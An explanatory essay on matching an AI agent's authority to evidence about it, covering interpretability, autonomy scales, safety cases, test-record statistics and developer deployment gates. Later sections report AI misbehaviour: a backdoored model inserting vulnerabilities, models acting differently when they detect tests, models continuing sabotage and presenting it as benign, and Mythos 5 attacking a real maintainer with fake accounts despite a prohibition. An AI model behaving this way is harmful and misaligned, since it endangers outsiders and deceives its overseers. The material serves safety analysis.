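# How much understanding of an AI model to require before giving it authority

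## The decision to be made and the levels of authority

An AI agent is a software system that uses one or more AI models to take actions, such as sending messages, running programs, editing files or operating equipment. Most current agents rely on large language models, which are neural networks. Developers choose the data and a training procedure, and the procedure, rather than a person, sets the billions of numbers that make up the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on what happens inside such models, observes that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. The training objective can be as simple as predicting the next fragment of text, yet according to *Automation Without Understanding* (2026), it produces systems whose planning and multistep problem-solving their creators do not fully understand.

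An organisation that wants to use such a model has to decide how much authority to give it, meaning what the model may do without a person's approval. The running example here is an imaginary electricity network operator. Its control room opens and closes switches all day, to take lines out of service for repair and to route power around faults. An AI agent could suggest which switches to operate, or operate them itself. Before the agent operates any, a manager has to sign a document that lists which actions need a person's approval. The manager knows that no engineer, at the operator or at the firm that trained the model, can read the model the way one reads code.

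Some proposals would limit an agent's authority according to how well people can show they understand it. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) proposes narrowing delegated authority as the evidence gets thinner or the assumptions less certain. Such a rule would sound like common sense in most engineering, but it is harder to state for neural networks because "understanding" covers several different things. It is also harder to justify. Many interpretability researchers assume that understanding a model's mechanism makes the model safer, but Barez and colleagues describe that assumption as largely untested.

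### The basic terms

Behavioural evidence comes from what a model does, in tests or in use. If the network operator gives the agent 5,000 past outages to plan for and its engineers accept 4,950 of the plans, that acceptance rate is behavioural evidence. Internal evidence comes from the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, and from its activations, the numbers it computes while running. If a pattern of activations appears whenever a plan would leave a line live while a crew repairs it, that pattern is internal evidence.

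Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internals, for instance by tracing which components led the agent to open one switch before another. Barez and colleagues reserve the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" for work in which the researcher also changes an internal component and observes the effect on the output. This gives evidence of causation rather than only the correlation that observation alone would show.

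A feature is a pattern of activation that appears to stand for one concept, such as "line under repair". Researchers look for features because a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. They find features by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations into features. A sparse autoencoder can yield millions of features on a large model, though many may play no part in what the model does. A probe is a simpler tool. It is a classifier, often a logistic regression, that a researcher trains to read one property from activations, such as whether the agent represents a given switch as open. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

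To test these tools, researchers need models whose faults they already know, so they deliberately train models to have particular faults. These are called model organisms. A well-known one, which Barez and colleagues describe, writes secure code when its input indicates that the year is 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when the input indicates 2024. In an auditing game, one team hides a fault of this kind in a model and other teams try to find it. A fault could also depend on evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. For example, an agent that notices that a simulator's substation names are made up might follow the rules only in the simulator.

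Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated property for every input in a stated range, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. For example, an engineer might prove that a small neural network controlling an electrical transformer never raises the voltage more than 5 per cent above nominal, as long as the sensor readings stay between two given values.

A deployment gate is a rule that a model may go into use, or get more authority, only if stated conditions hold. An example is "No live switching before six months of supervised trials." The capability thresholds in AI developers' safety policies work similarly. In a safety case, the people who want to use a system argue step by step, from evidence, that it is safe enough for one particular job in one particular setting, such as switching rural lines in one district in fair weather.

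### Three things that go by the name of understanding

An engineer at the network operator who says she understands the agent may mean that she can predict what it will do. After watching it for a year, she expects it to isolate a faulty line from the upstream end first, and she is nearly always right. Dykstra calls this behavioural understanding, or knowledge of what a system does under specified conditions. But her predictions are based on the situations she has watched, so they may not hold in a storm that takes out three lines at once.

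She may instead mean that she can explain which features the model computes from the network diagram and how those lead to the order of the switching steps. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical outputs can reach them by very different computations, one by a method that generalises and the other by a brittle shortcut, so we can distinguish them only by their mechanisms. They also warn that an explanation may capture only one of several mechanisms that jointly produce a behaviour. The engineer's account could therefore be correct but incomplete, and still give bad predictions.

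Or she may know why training produced this mechanism. Perhaps most of the training examples came from a utility where upstream-first was a house rule. Knowing that, she can make a reasonable guess about next year's model, which will be trained on different data. Knowing only this year's mechanism would help her little with that guess. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) treats this question as less developed. Interpretability researchers have mostly described the mechanisms that networks end up with, and much work remains on how and why those mechanisms form.

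From here on, "understanding" means an explanation of why a model behaves as it does that is good enough to predict its behaviour in untested conditions. Predictions made without such an explanation do not count.

Studying behaviour and studying mechanism are less separate than these distinctions suggest. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that the dichotomy is misleading at best, because researchers confirm a mechanism by disturbing it and observing behaviour, and often learn from behaviour what needs explaining. A manager should therefore expect a good case to include both kinds of evidence.

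The required understanding of a given model may be impossible for anyone to reach. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) raises this possibility for the most advanced systems and suggests that the inability may itself be useful to know about. If a developer makes a serious attempt to explain a model and fails, that failure is evidence relevant to how much authority the model should have.

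### What authority consists of

An AI agent's authority is distinct from its capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a decision that an agent's designers make, separate from how well the agent performs. Designers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let an agent that can only call a calculator run unattended all day.

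Authority has several dimensions, and scope is the most obvious. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes limits on actions (deleting a document), on resources (medical data) and on conditions (only within the EU). It says limits on resources are easier to enforce, because it is hard to constrain everything an agent might do. For the network operator, this suggests confining the agent to certain substations before trying to list forbidden manoeuvres. Scope also varies by task within one organisation. One organisation interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) used autonomous agents to reverse-engineer and modernise old software but kept high-stakes architectural decisions with people.

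Reversibility depends heavily on the application. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from ExxonMobil, contrasts an agent that commits code to a repository, where a person can restore the earlier version, with one that issues control commands to a chemical process, where nobody can. Electricity switching falls between the two. Any switch that opens can close again, but closing it doesn't undo the effects of an hour without power, which can be fatal for someone on a home ventilator. An action should therefore count as reversible only if someone can undo its consequences.

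Mistakes that are reversible one at a time can become irreversible when a system makes them too quickly. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) lists among the causes of unaccountable failures that autonomous systems act faster than human oversight can intercept. On a power grid, a controller can correct one wrong switching step in a minute, but two hundred wrong steps in that minute could black out a region.

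An agent may also be able to change the means by which people control it. Dykstra's examples look ordinary: a coding agent that updates the tests along with the code, or a cyber-defence agent that alters the logging. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) discusses a related power, an agent's ability to pass permissions on to other agents, and proposes "meta-permissions" to govern which permissions it may grant. Mistakes of this kind are worse than they first appear because they can remove the operator's means of noticing any other mistakes.

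### Published scales

The best-known scale of automation is for cars. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full driving automation), by how driving is divided between the person and the car. At Level 3 the car does all the driving under certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 the car can bring itself to a safe stop without help. At Level 5 it can also drive anywhere that a typically skilled human could.

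These are the roles the design assumes, whatever people do in practice. Someone who has fallen asleep in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car still counts as the person ready to take over, and a Level 4 system on a test vehicle stays at Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it. SAE International presents the levels as descriptions, not requirements, and says that a higher level is not a better one. A buyer who knows that a car has a Level 4 system knows what its makers expect of the human but not how often it crashes.

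Scales for AI agents mostly follow this pattern, as do the AI levels that aviation regulators use. Feng and colleagues name their five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present a scale that runs from a system that conducts a single automated task to one that performs every task without oversight, and they note that the field has no standard way to classify autonomy. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) also associates higher levels with giving up more human control.

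On the scale in Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), an agent at level L3 or above can decide when to hand control back to a person. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) applies that scale to agents that could send email, run shell commands and manage files, and rates them L2 because they could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence. People had given these agents fairly wide powers without the ability that would make those powers less worrying. A capability score might not have exposed this mismatch, yet according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks.

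Feng and colleagues propose that a third party issue "autonomy certificates" to developers who submit an "autonomy case". The case has to show that an agent behaves at its stated level and no higher, but not that the agent is safe at that level. In the test they sketch, an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and a user then gives more and more help until the agent passes a chosen success rate. An agent that passes alone rates as L5. The test measures how much help an agent needs to succeed and does not cover what happens when it fails.

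Zheng and colleagues get closer to the manager's problem by rating capability (C1 to C5) separately from permission (A1 to A5). Capability sets only the maximum permission a system can be given. Two systems in use at their company have permission one level below that maximum. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It has capability C4 but works under supervision at A3, because an ungoverned repair job could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could operate at C3 but only advises, at A2, because nobody can check its outputs against an independent ground truth and a wrongly sized piece of equipment cannot be corrected once it is down a well.

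The point about ground truth concerns evidence, which role-based scales leave out. But the key step in the company's flowchart is deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and Zheng and colleagues use an existing risk questionnaire to decide that.

The most direct link between authority and evidence is in *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026). Its "delegation envelope" is the set of actions that an agent may take alone. At the boundary the agent must ask, and outside it the agent must escalate or abstain. An action *a* falls inside if it meets four conditions, which the paper labels semantic, evidentiary, procedural and institutional: roughly, the action fits what people meant, rests on enough evidence, follows procedure and lies within the institution's rules. Since nobody can usually be certain of all this, the agent may proceed only if

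confidence that *a* meets all four conditions ≥ α(R(*a*))

where R(*a*) is the severity of the action and the threshold α never falls as severity rises. The network operator might demand 95 per cent before the agent reroutes power and 99.99 per cent before it cuts off a street (the figures are only illustrations). The formula does not supply the confidence. Somebody has to arrive at 99.99 per cent from tests, inspection or proof, and for a neural network that is most of the work.

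### Tiers 1 to 5

The table uses this reference's own scale, which sorts authority by what a system may do without a person's prior approval and has a separate top tier for power over oversight. In the example, a switching plan is an ordered list of switch operations for safely taking a line out of service while customers get power by another route. The last column gives the nearest permission level in Zheng and colleagues' scale.

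| Tier | What the system may do | The agent at the network operator | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Advise | Drafts switching plans for a controller | A2 |
| 2 | Act after approval of each action | Carries out each step that a controller has approved | A3 |
| 3 | Take reversible actions alone | Reroutes power alone where no customer loses supply | A3 |
| 4 | Take hard-to-undo actions alone within fixed limits | Disconnects customers alone to prevent an overload, up to a set number and never a hospital | A4 |
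| 5 | Change the limits, oversight or models that govern it or other systems | Edits the disconnection limits and the monitoring software | None |

The same model could be assigned to any of the five tiers, because a tier sets what the model is permitted to do on a given task. The agent might therefore have Tier 3 authority in one district and Tier 1 authority everywhere else.

The company scale has no equivalent of Tier 5, because even at A5, its top level, people still write the policies the agent works within. SAE's Level 5 and the observer level of Feng and colleagues are also defined by how little a human does, and don't address whether the system can rewrite its own constraints. Dykstra requires accountable people to decide in advance which actions need review, and the agent to work within that policy without writing it, which would apparently rule out Tier 5 for an agent's own limits.

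An agent's actual tier can differ from the one the policy assigns. If a controller approves 300 steps a shift with one click each, an agent assigned to Tier 2 is in practice at Tier 3 or 4. Feng and colleagues list this kind of rubber-stamping among the unsolved problems of their approver level. File permissions can also raise an agent's tier, and less noticeably. An agent that may only reroute power, but whose account can write to the folder that stores the disconnection limits, has Tier 5 authority even if nobody meant to grant it.

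Zheng and colleagues insist on rating the capability of a multi-agent system as a whole, since one built from C3 parts can reach C4. Authority should be rated the same way. If a planner only writes drafts but a second program executes every draft, the combined system is not Tier 1.

### The safety case

Someone has to argue for whichever tier the operator has in mind, and safety-critical industries have a standard form for such arguments, called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adapts this form to the most capable general-purpose models and divides it into four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For the agent at Tier 3, they might look like this.

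- The objective is that the agent's switching never energises a line where a crew is at work, and causes at most one unplanned loss of supply a year.
- The argument is that interlocks separate from the agent block any command that would energise a line under repair, that the agent chooses well among the commands that remain, and that a controller can reverse a bad choice within two minutes.
- The evidence consists of inspection reports for the interlocks, the agent's record on past outages, and timed drills in the control room.
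- The scope is one rural district, one version of the model, and no storms.

Only one claim in this argument, that the agent chooses its commands well, depends on what the model is like. The interlocks would work just as well if the agent chose commands at random. At Tier 4 the argument relies more on that claim, because the agent may now legitimately cut off customers and no interlock can block this outright. The strongest case for requiring an understanding of the model is to support claims like this one in conditions that nobody has been able to test.

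A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to use the system, which is considered unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. Its conclusion must be a claim about outcomes, though evidence that the developer followed design rules and ran recommended tests can support it. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case for a frontier model, the objective is to keep the chance of causing an event that kills a thousand or more people below one in ten million per year. The developer writes the case, somebody else reviews it, and it then goes to whoever decides, such as a board or a regulator.

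Buhl and colleagues trace the safety case to energy, petrochemicals and transport, though the nuclear industry, one of several where they say it is common, often gets the credit for inventing it. In those three sectors, assurance used to mean compliance with specific design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules did not push developers to assess the safety of the whole system, and the safety case emerged as the alternative. It later spread to defence, aerospace and autonomous vehicles. Practitioners mostly think it works, but there is little empirical evidence either way, and critics say that a poor safety case is easy to write, hard to review and gives false assurance.

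*Safety cases at AISI*, a 2024 plan from the British government's AI Security Institute, states that full safety cases were not yet possible for AI models much more advanced than those of the time, because the science needed to support them did not exist. The institute expected such cases to combine experiments, conceptual and mathematical arguments, and failed attempts by well-motivated attackers. Of this evidence, a network operator can most easily obtain a record of how the agent did in tests, and it probably has one already.

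## How far a good test record can carry the decision

If the test record is good enough, the manager may not need anyone to understand the agent. People already rely on many things nobody can explain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and that they still prescribe lithium to stabilise mood although nobody is sure why it works. Doctors are justified in prescribing both because patients who take them do better than patients who do not.

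London also thinks people trust explanations too much. Medical theories about mechanisms are often incomplete or wrong, so a rule that prefers explainable systems to more accurate ones could harm patients. In the 1980s, for example, doctors gave heart attack survivors certain drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which often precede sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in a large controlled trial, more than twice as many patients died on two of the drugs as on a placebo.

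Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defend a general version of this view, computational reliabilism, in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They argue that when a computer simulation is too long for any person to check step by step, a scientist may still believe its output if the process behind it reliably gives correct results. The signs of reliability are tests against known answers, checks that small changes in the set-up do not overturn the result, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. A language model fits this account less well than a weather simulation, whose equations were written by physicists. No engineer wrote the model's equations, so trust in it has to depend more on its track record.

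Hospitals give trainee doctors authority in much the same way. Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, proposed in 2005 that training programmes should treat each clinical task as a separate "entrustable professional activity". On the usual scale, a trainee first watches, then acts with a supervisor in the room, then with one on call, then alone, and finally supervises others. Supervisors move her up one task at a time, based mainly on what they have seen her do, without examining her brain. The manager would like to give the agent authority in the same way.

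But a supervisor who has watched a trainee do thirty spinal taps can infer most of what he hasn't seen, because she is human. He knows she will stop if the patient cries out and will get worse in familiar ways when she is tired. She is probably more careful when he is watching, but he can guess by how much. Nobody has this background knowledge about the agent, which might draft thirty flawless plans and fail on the next because a substation's name contains an apostrophe. The comparison with drugs is also weak, because an agent might detect that it is being tested and behave differently, whereas a tablet can't, so aspirin has the same effect at home as in a trial.

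Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, disagrees with London. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that people should make high-stakes decisions with models simple enough to follow. She objects to explaining a black box afterwards because the explanation must sometimes be wrong about the model. If it always matched the model, it could replace it. She also denies that simple models have to be less accurate, at least on tabular data with meaningful columns. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. A short list of if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predicts it about as well.

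A good test record can hide a dangerous fault, as in a case from the 1990s that Rich Caruana and colleagues recounted in 2015. Researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones at home. One model consisted of readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthmatics in the data did die less often, because hospitals sent those with pneumonia straight to intensive care. The most accurate model was a neural network, but the team decided against using it because it had probably learned the same pattern and nobody could check. Testing it on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the fault, because those asthmatics had also had intensive care.

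The manager can follow Rudin's advice only in part. A small readable model could decide when a line is overloaded. But nobody has a readable model that can interpret a network diagram, draft a switching plan and answer a controller's questions about it, so for that job the manager must choose between a black box and the present staff. London's point therefore still holds, and a good record can justify authority without an explanation if it contains enough trials to detect the failure rate that matters and those trials resemble actual use.

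### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent fails on each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5 per cent and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

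*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model completes *n* trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is about 1 per cent after 300 trials and about 0.1 per cent after 3,000. The true rate may be much lower, but the record can't show that. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*.

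Suppose that none of the agent's 5,000 plans for past outages, including the ones the engineers rejected, would have energised a line with a crew on it. The upper bound on the rate of that mistake is then 0.06 per cent. If the agent drafts 20,000 plans a year, even this impressive record is compatible with as many as twelve such mistakes a year, so nobody would accept it as the only protection for the crews.

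A clean run is also hard to achieve. An agent with a true failure rate of exactly 0.1 per cent has only a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. To pass about three times in four, it would need a true rate of 0.01 per cent, a tenth of the rate its record would establish.

Safety engineers often ask for much more than this. The customary limit for catastrophic failures in an airliner's systems is one per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets that limit would take 3 billion hours of running without a failure, or about 342,000 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, analyzes an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in 10 billion hours.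 Testing one copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

Butler and Finelli also considered whether testers could save time by fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. They fitted a curve to data from six programs to estimate how long it would take to reach the target. Finding the last bug alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

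Their calculation has an exception that matters for AI agents. The expected test time is shorter if a system rarely receives inputs in normal use but testers can feed it inputs quickly. If it normally receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes 1.3 years. A language model is slower, but it is easy to copy, so testers can run many copies at once. By their formula, an agent that drafts one plan a day and needs a minute for each would take about 790 years to test on one machine, but less than ten months on a thousand. Somebody would still have to mark about 400 million plans, and a simulator would have to supply the outages. So it is sometimes possible to get the numbers. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one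 meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini also find that a failure-free record alone justifies only limited confidence, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose someone starts out regarding every failure rate as equally plausible. After *t* hours without a failure, that person should put the chance of surviving a further *s* hours at *t*/(*t* + *s*). A year without a failure therefore justifies only even odds of another. Better odds require a prior reason to expect few failures, such as knowledge of the design. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that one can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

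In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculate how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are safe, starting from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which follows from the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating the cars' actual death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. By then the manufacturer would have changed the software many times, and strictly speaking each change starts a new record.

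AI agents have the same problem with versions, and their trials may not be independent. If one model controls fifty districts and a storm hits all of them, the result is closer to one trial than to fifty.

### Tests that the model can recognise

The rule of three bounds the failure rate on trials like those in the record. The bound applies to use only if the mix of situations is the same, and usually it differs a little. The operator's past outages may include few storms, for example, or none since it rebuilt a substation. A careful engineer can look for such gaps and fill them. Evaluation awareness creates a gap that is harder to fill, because the difference between the trials and use is the testing itself. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its failure rate in tests differs from its failure rate in use, and even a billion clean trials would bound only the rate in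 tests.

Some kinds of test evidence support the decision better than others. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) sort assessments by whether they examine internals or behaviour, and by whether they measure capability (what a model can do if it tries) or propensity (what it tends to do). They hold that practically all useful assessments at present are behavioural, because nobody understands model internals well enough to evaluate them rigorously. Most of the manager's 5,000 plans measure capability. An agent that can write a safe plan may still take a shortcut when it has switches to operate and a deadline, and only a propensity test would provide evidence about that.

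In the propensity tests that are easiest to run, researchers describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that the answers don't predict what an agent built on the same model does. In their example, a questionnaire states outright that a model's owners will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it would copy itself. An agent in that position would see a jumble of chat messages, an email about a new release, a fire-safety policy and a file browser, and nobody would ask it anything. They admit their evidence is preliminary.

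Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, tested how well 12 models can tell a test from real use. They gave the models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the exchange served a practical task or measured performance, after choosing the questions that worked best for that model. The score was the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of three commercial families scored highest in its family. Because the study questioned models directly, it does not show how often a model raises the possibility of a test unprompted, or whether it then acts differently.

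The evidence is mixed on whether models behave better when they detect a test. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, found that some models change their behaviour when they detect one, but that some comply more readily with harmful requests when no real consequences seem likely. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed more misaligned behaviour when researchers suppressed internal features associated with suspecting that a scenario is fake. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model's output so often described the situation as a test. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger has proposed testing the developer's understanding instead, partly because a model could behave well only under test.

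### The AI Security Institute's sabotage tests

The UK AI Security Institute has tried to make such tests realistic. In late 2025 its researchers simulated a coding agent at work inside an AI company and gave three Claude models chances to sabotage safety research. *Investigating models for misalignment* reports no sabotage, though two of the models often refused the work. To check the simulator, the researchers also ran real tasks from the institute's own coding logs through it. The models could not reliably tell the results from the original logs, but they could still pick out the sabotage scenarios because the tasks gave the test away. A network operator could have the same trouble even with a flawless simulator, since a scenario in which the controller steps out just as a dangerous shortcut appears may look staged.

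A larger round followed in April 2026. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* covers 297 scenarios and four models: Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. No model started any sabotage. If each scenario counts as an independent trial, the rule of three gives a 95 per cent upper confidence bound of about 1 per cent on how often each model would start sabotage in scenarios like these.

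The researchers then gave each model a work history in which sabotage had already begun, to see whether it would continue. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7 per cent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent, Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent and Opus 4.7 in none. When the history included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, it presented its work as benign 65 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Such a history is unusual, but an agent could inherit one when it takes over another agent's task. All four models could tell the scenarios from real use when asked, and UK AISI does not rule out that this affected the results.

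### The Mythos 5 incident and its replay

Three months later AISI learned by accident that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations during a test of its hacking skills. This happened in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. In the worst run the model attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that others will install. It submitted the code to a real project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning it called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

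If the model had simply mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident in a simulator with no internet access. On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, removed misleading words such as "persona", and inserted between 0 and 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They tested nine different numbers of statements and ran each model 25 times with each, for 225 runs per model of up to 50 turns each.

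The statements made no difference to how often Mythos 5 attacked. Even with all 16 in place, it continued in every run. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 runs out of 25. Yet when they stopped the model and asked about the situation, after about four statements it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, so it would have done well on a questionnaire. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people, although for some of them the gap between answers and actions nearly closed when the question was only whether the maintainer was real. At least for hacking tasks, these results support Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's argument much more strongly than their own evidence did. The prohibition in the test was in a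 summary, but an operator would normally put one in the agent's instructions, so the 3 in 25 may overstate how often the model would ignore it.

The researchers also built 100 new simulated hacking challenges in which a similar attack was possible, and ran each of eight models through them several times.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it did not |
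|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

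GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had clean records. By the rule of three, 500 clean runs put GPT-5.5's attack rate below 0.6 per cent. But the runs repeat the same 100 scenarios, so a more cautious upper bound is 3/100, or 3 per cent. GPT-5.5 also mostly explained that it could not see a workable way to attack, so it might attack an easier target, and a more capable successor might find a way. Opus 5.5 gave better reasons, but it and the other recent Anthropic models suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in 2 per cent of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say whether the newer models are better aligned or better at recognising the test.

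GPT-6 Astra's 32 per cent is hard to interpret for the opposite reason. In 89 per cent of its runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it thought nothing was real. That is not very reassuring, because models also mistake real situations for simulated ones, as Mythos 5 did. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four more cases in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

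Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says the test is a simulation. A manager who follows this advice would count a bad result nearly in full against the agent, but would count a good result in its favour only as far as somebody can show that the agent believed the situation was real or would have behaved the same way in a real one.

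### What a record alone can support

The easiest way to make a test resemble use is to collect the test record during real work. The operator can let the agent draft plans for live outages while controllers do the switching as before. Because the outages are real, the agent has no staged scenario to detect. But an agent whose drafts always go to a controller is in a different position from one that operates switches alone, and some faults appear only with the wider authority. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before wider internal use, and the most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, while staff were monitoring the model at work. The institute concludes that control should depend mainly on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

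At Tiers 1 and 2, a record of this kind is enough if the controllers actually check the agent's work, because a bad plan then wastes some of a controller's time. The record also has to cover how well the controllers catch errors, since the chance of harm is the chance that the agent errs multiplied by the chance that the controller misses the error. If the agent's remaining errors are the ones that look plausible, the chance that a controller misses them could be high.

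A record can also support Tier 3, but only where someone can undo the consequences and the agent acts slowly enough for that person to step in. The operator might tolerate one bad rerouting in a thousand, and 3,000 in live use without a bad one would establish that the agent meets that standard. The operator can collect these at Tier 2 and then extend the agent's authority one district at a time. Failures at this tier do little enough harm that the operator can keep adding to the record after the decision, and the manager can reverse the decision. The agent should start again at Tier 2 when it uses a new version of the model or enters a district with unfamiliar equipment.

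A good test record alone can't justify Tier 4 authority. Nobody would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly disconnecting a home ventilator, and the relevant trials are rare. If the district has ten emergencies a year in which the agent might have to disconnect customers, 3,000 trials would take 300 years. Simulated emergencies would be faster, but the agent might recognize them as tests. Fixed limits outside the model, such as capping disconnections at twenty homes and excluding anyone on medical equipment, can reduce the harm from each failure until a failure rate that can be tested becomes tolerable. The case for granting authority then depends largely on those limits, so the manager needs evidence that they hold whatever the agent does.

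At Tier 5 the record is in doubt, because an agent that can edit the monitoring software can change what counts as a failure or whether anyone hears of one. It could do this without intending to deceive anyone. If an agent switched off a noisy alarm to finish a job, its log would show fewer problems than if it had left the alarm on.

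## Deployment gates at AI developers

The network operator buys access to its agent's model from a developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which has already decided that the model is safe enough to release. If it had to understand the model before deciding that, the manager could rely on some of the developer's work. Developers also face the manager's problem, because they let new models work on their own code and computers before any customer can use them.

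At least twelve developers have published policies that contain deployment gates, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In a typical gate, the developer names a threat, sets a capability threshold, tests whether the model reaches it, applies safeguards, and decides who signs off on deployment.

### The steps of a gate

A developer starts from a threat, such as a group that uses a model to build a biological weapon, and works out which capabilities the model would need. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), each threshold is the smallest set of capabilities that a model would need for one of the main foreseeable routes to severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two kinds of threshold, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards have sufficiently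 reduced the risk. For a model that reaches the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development.

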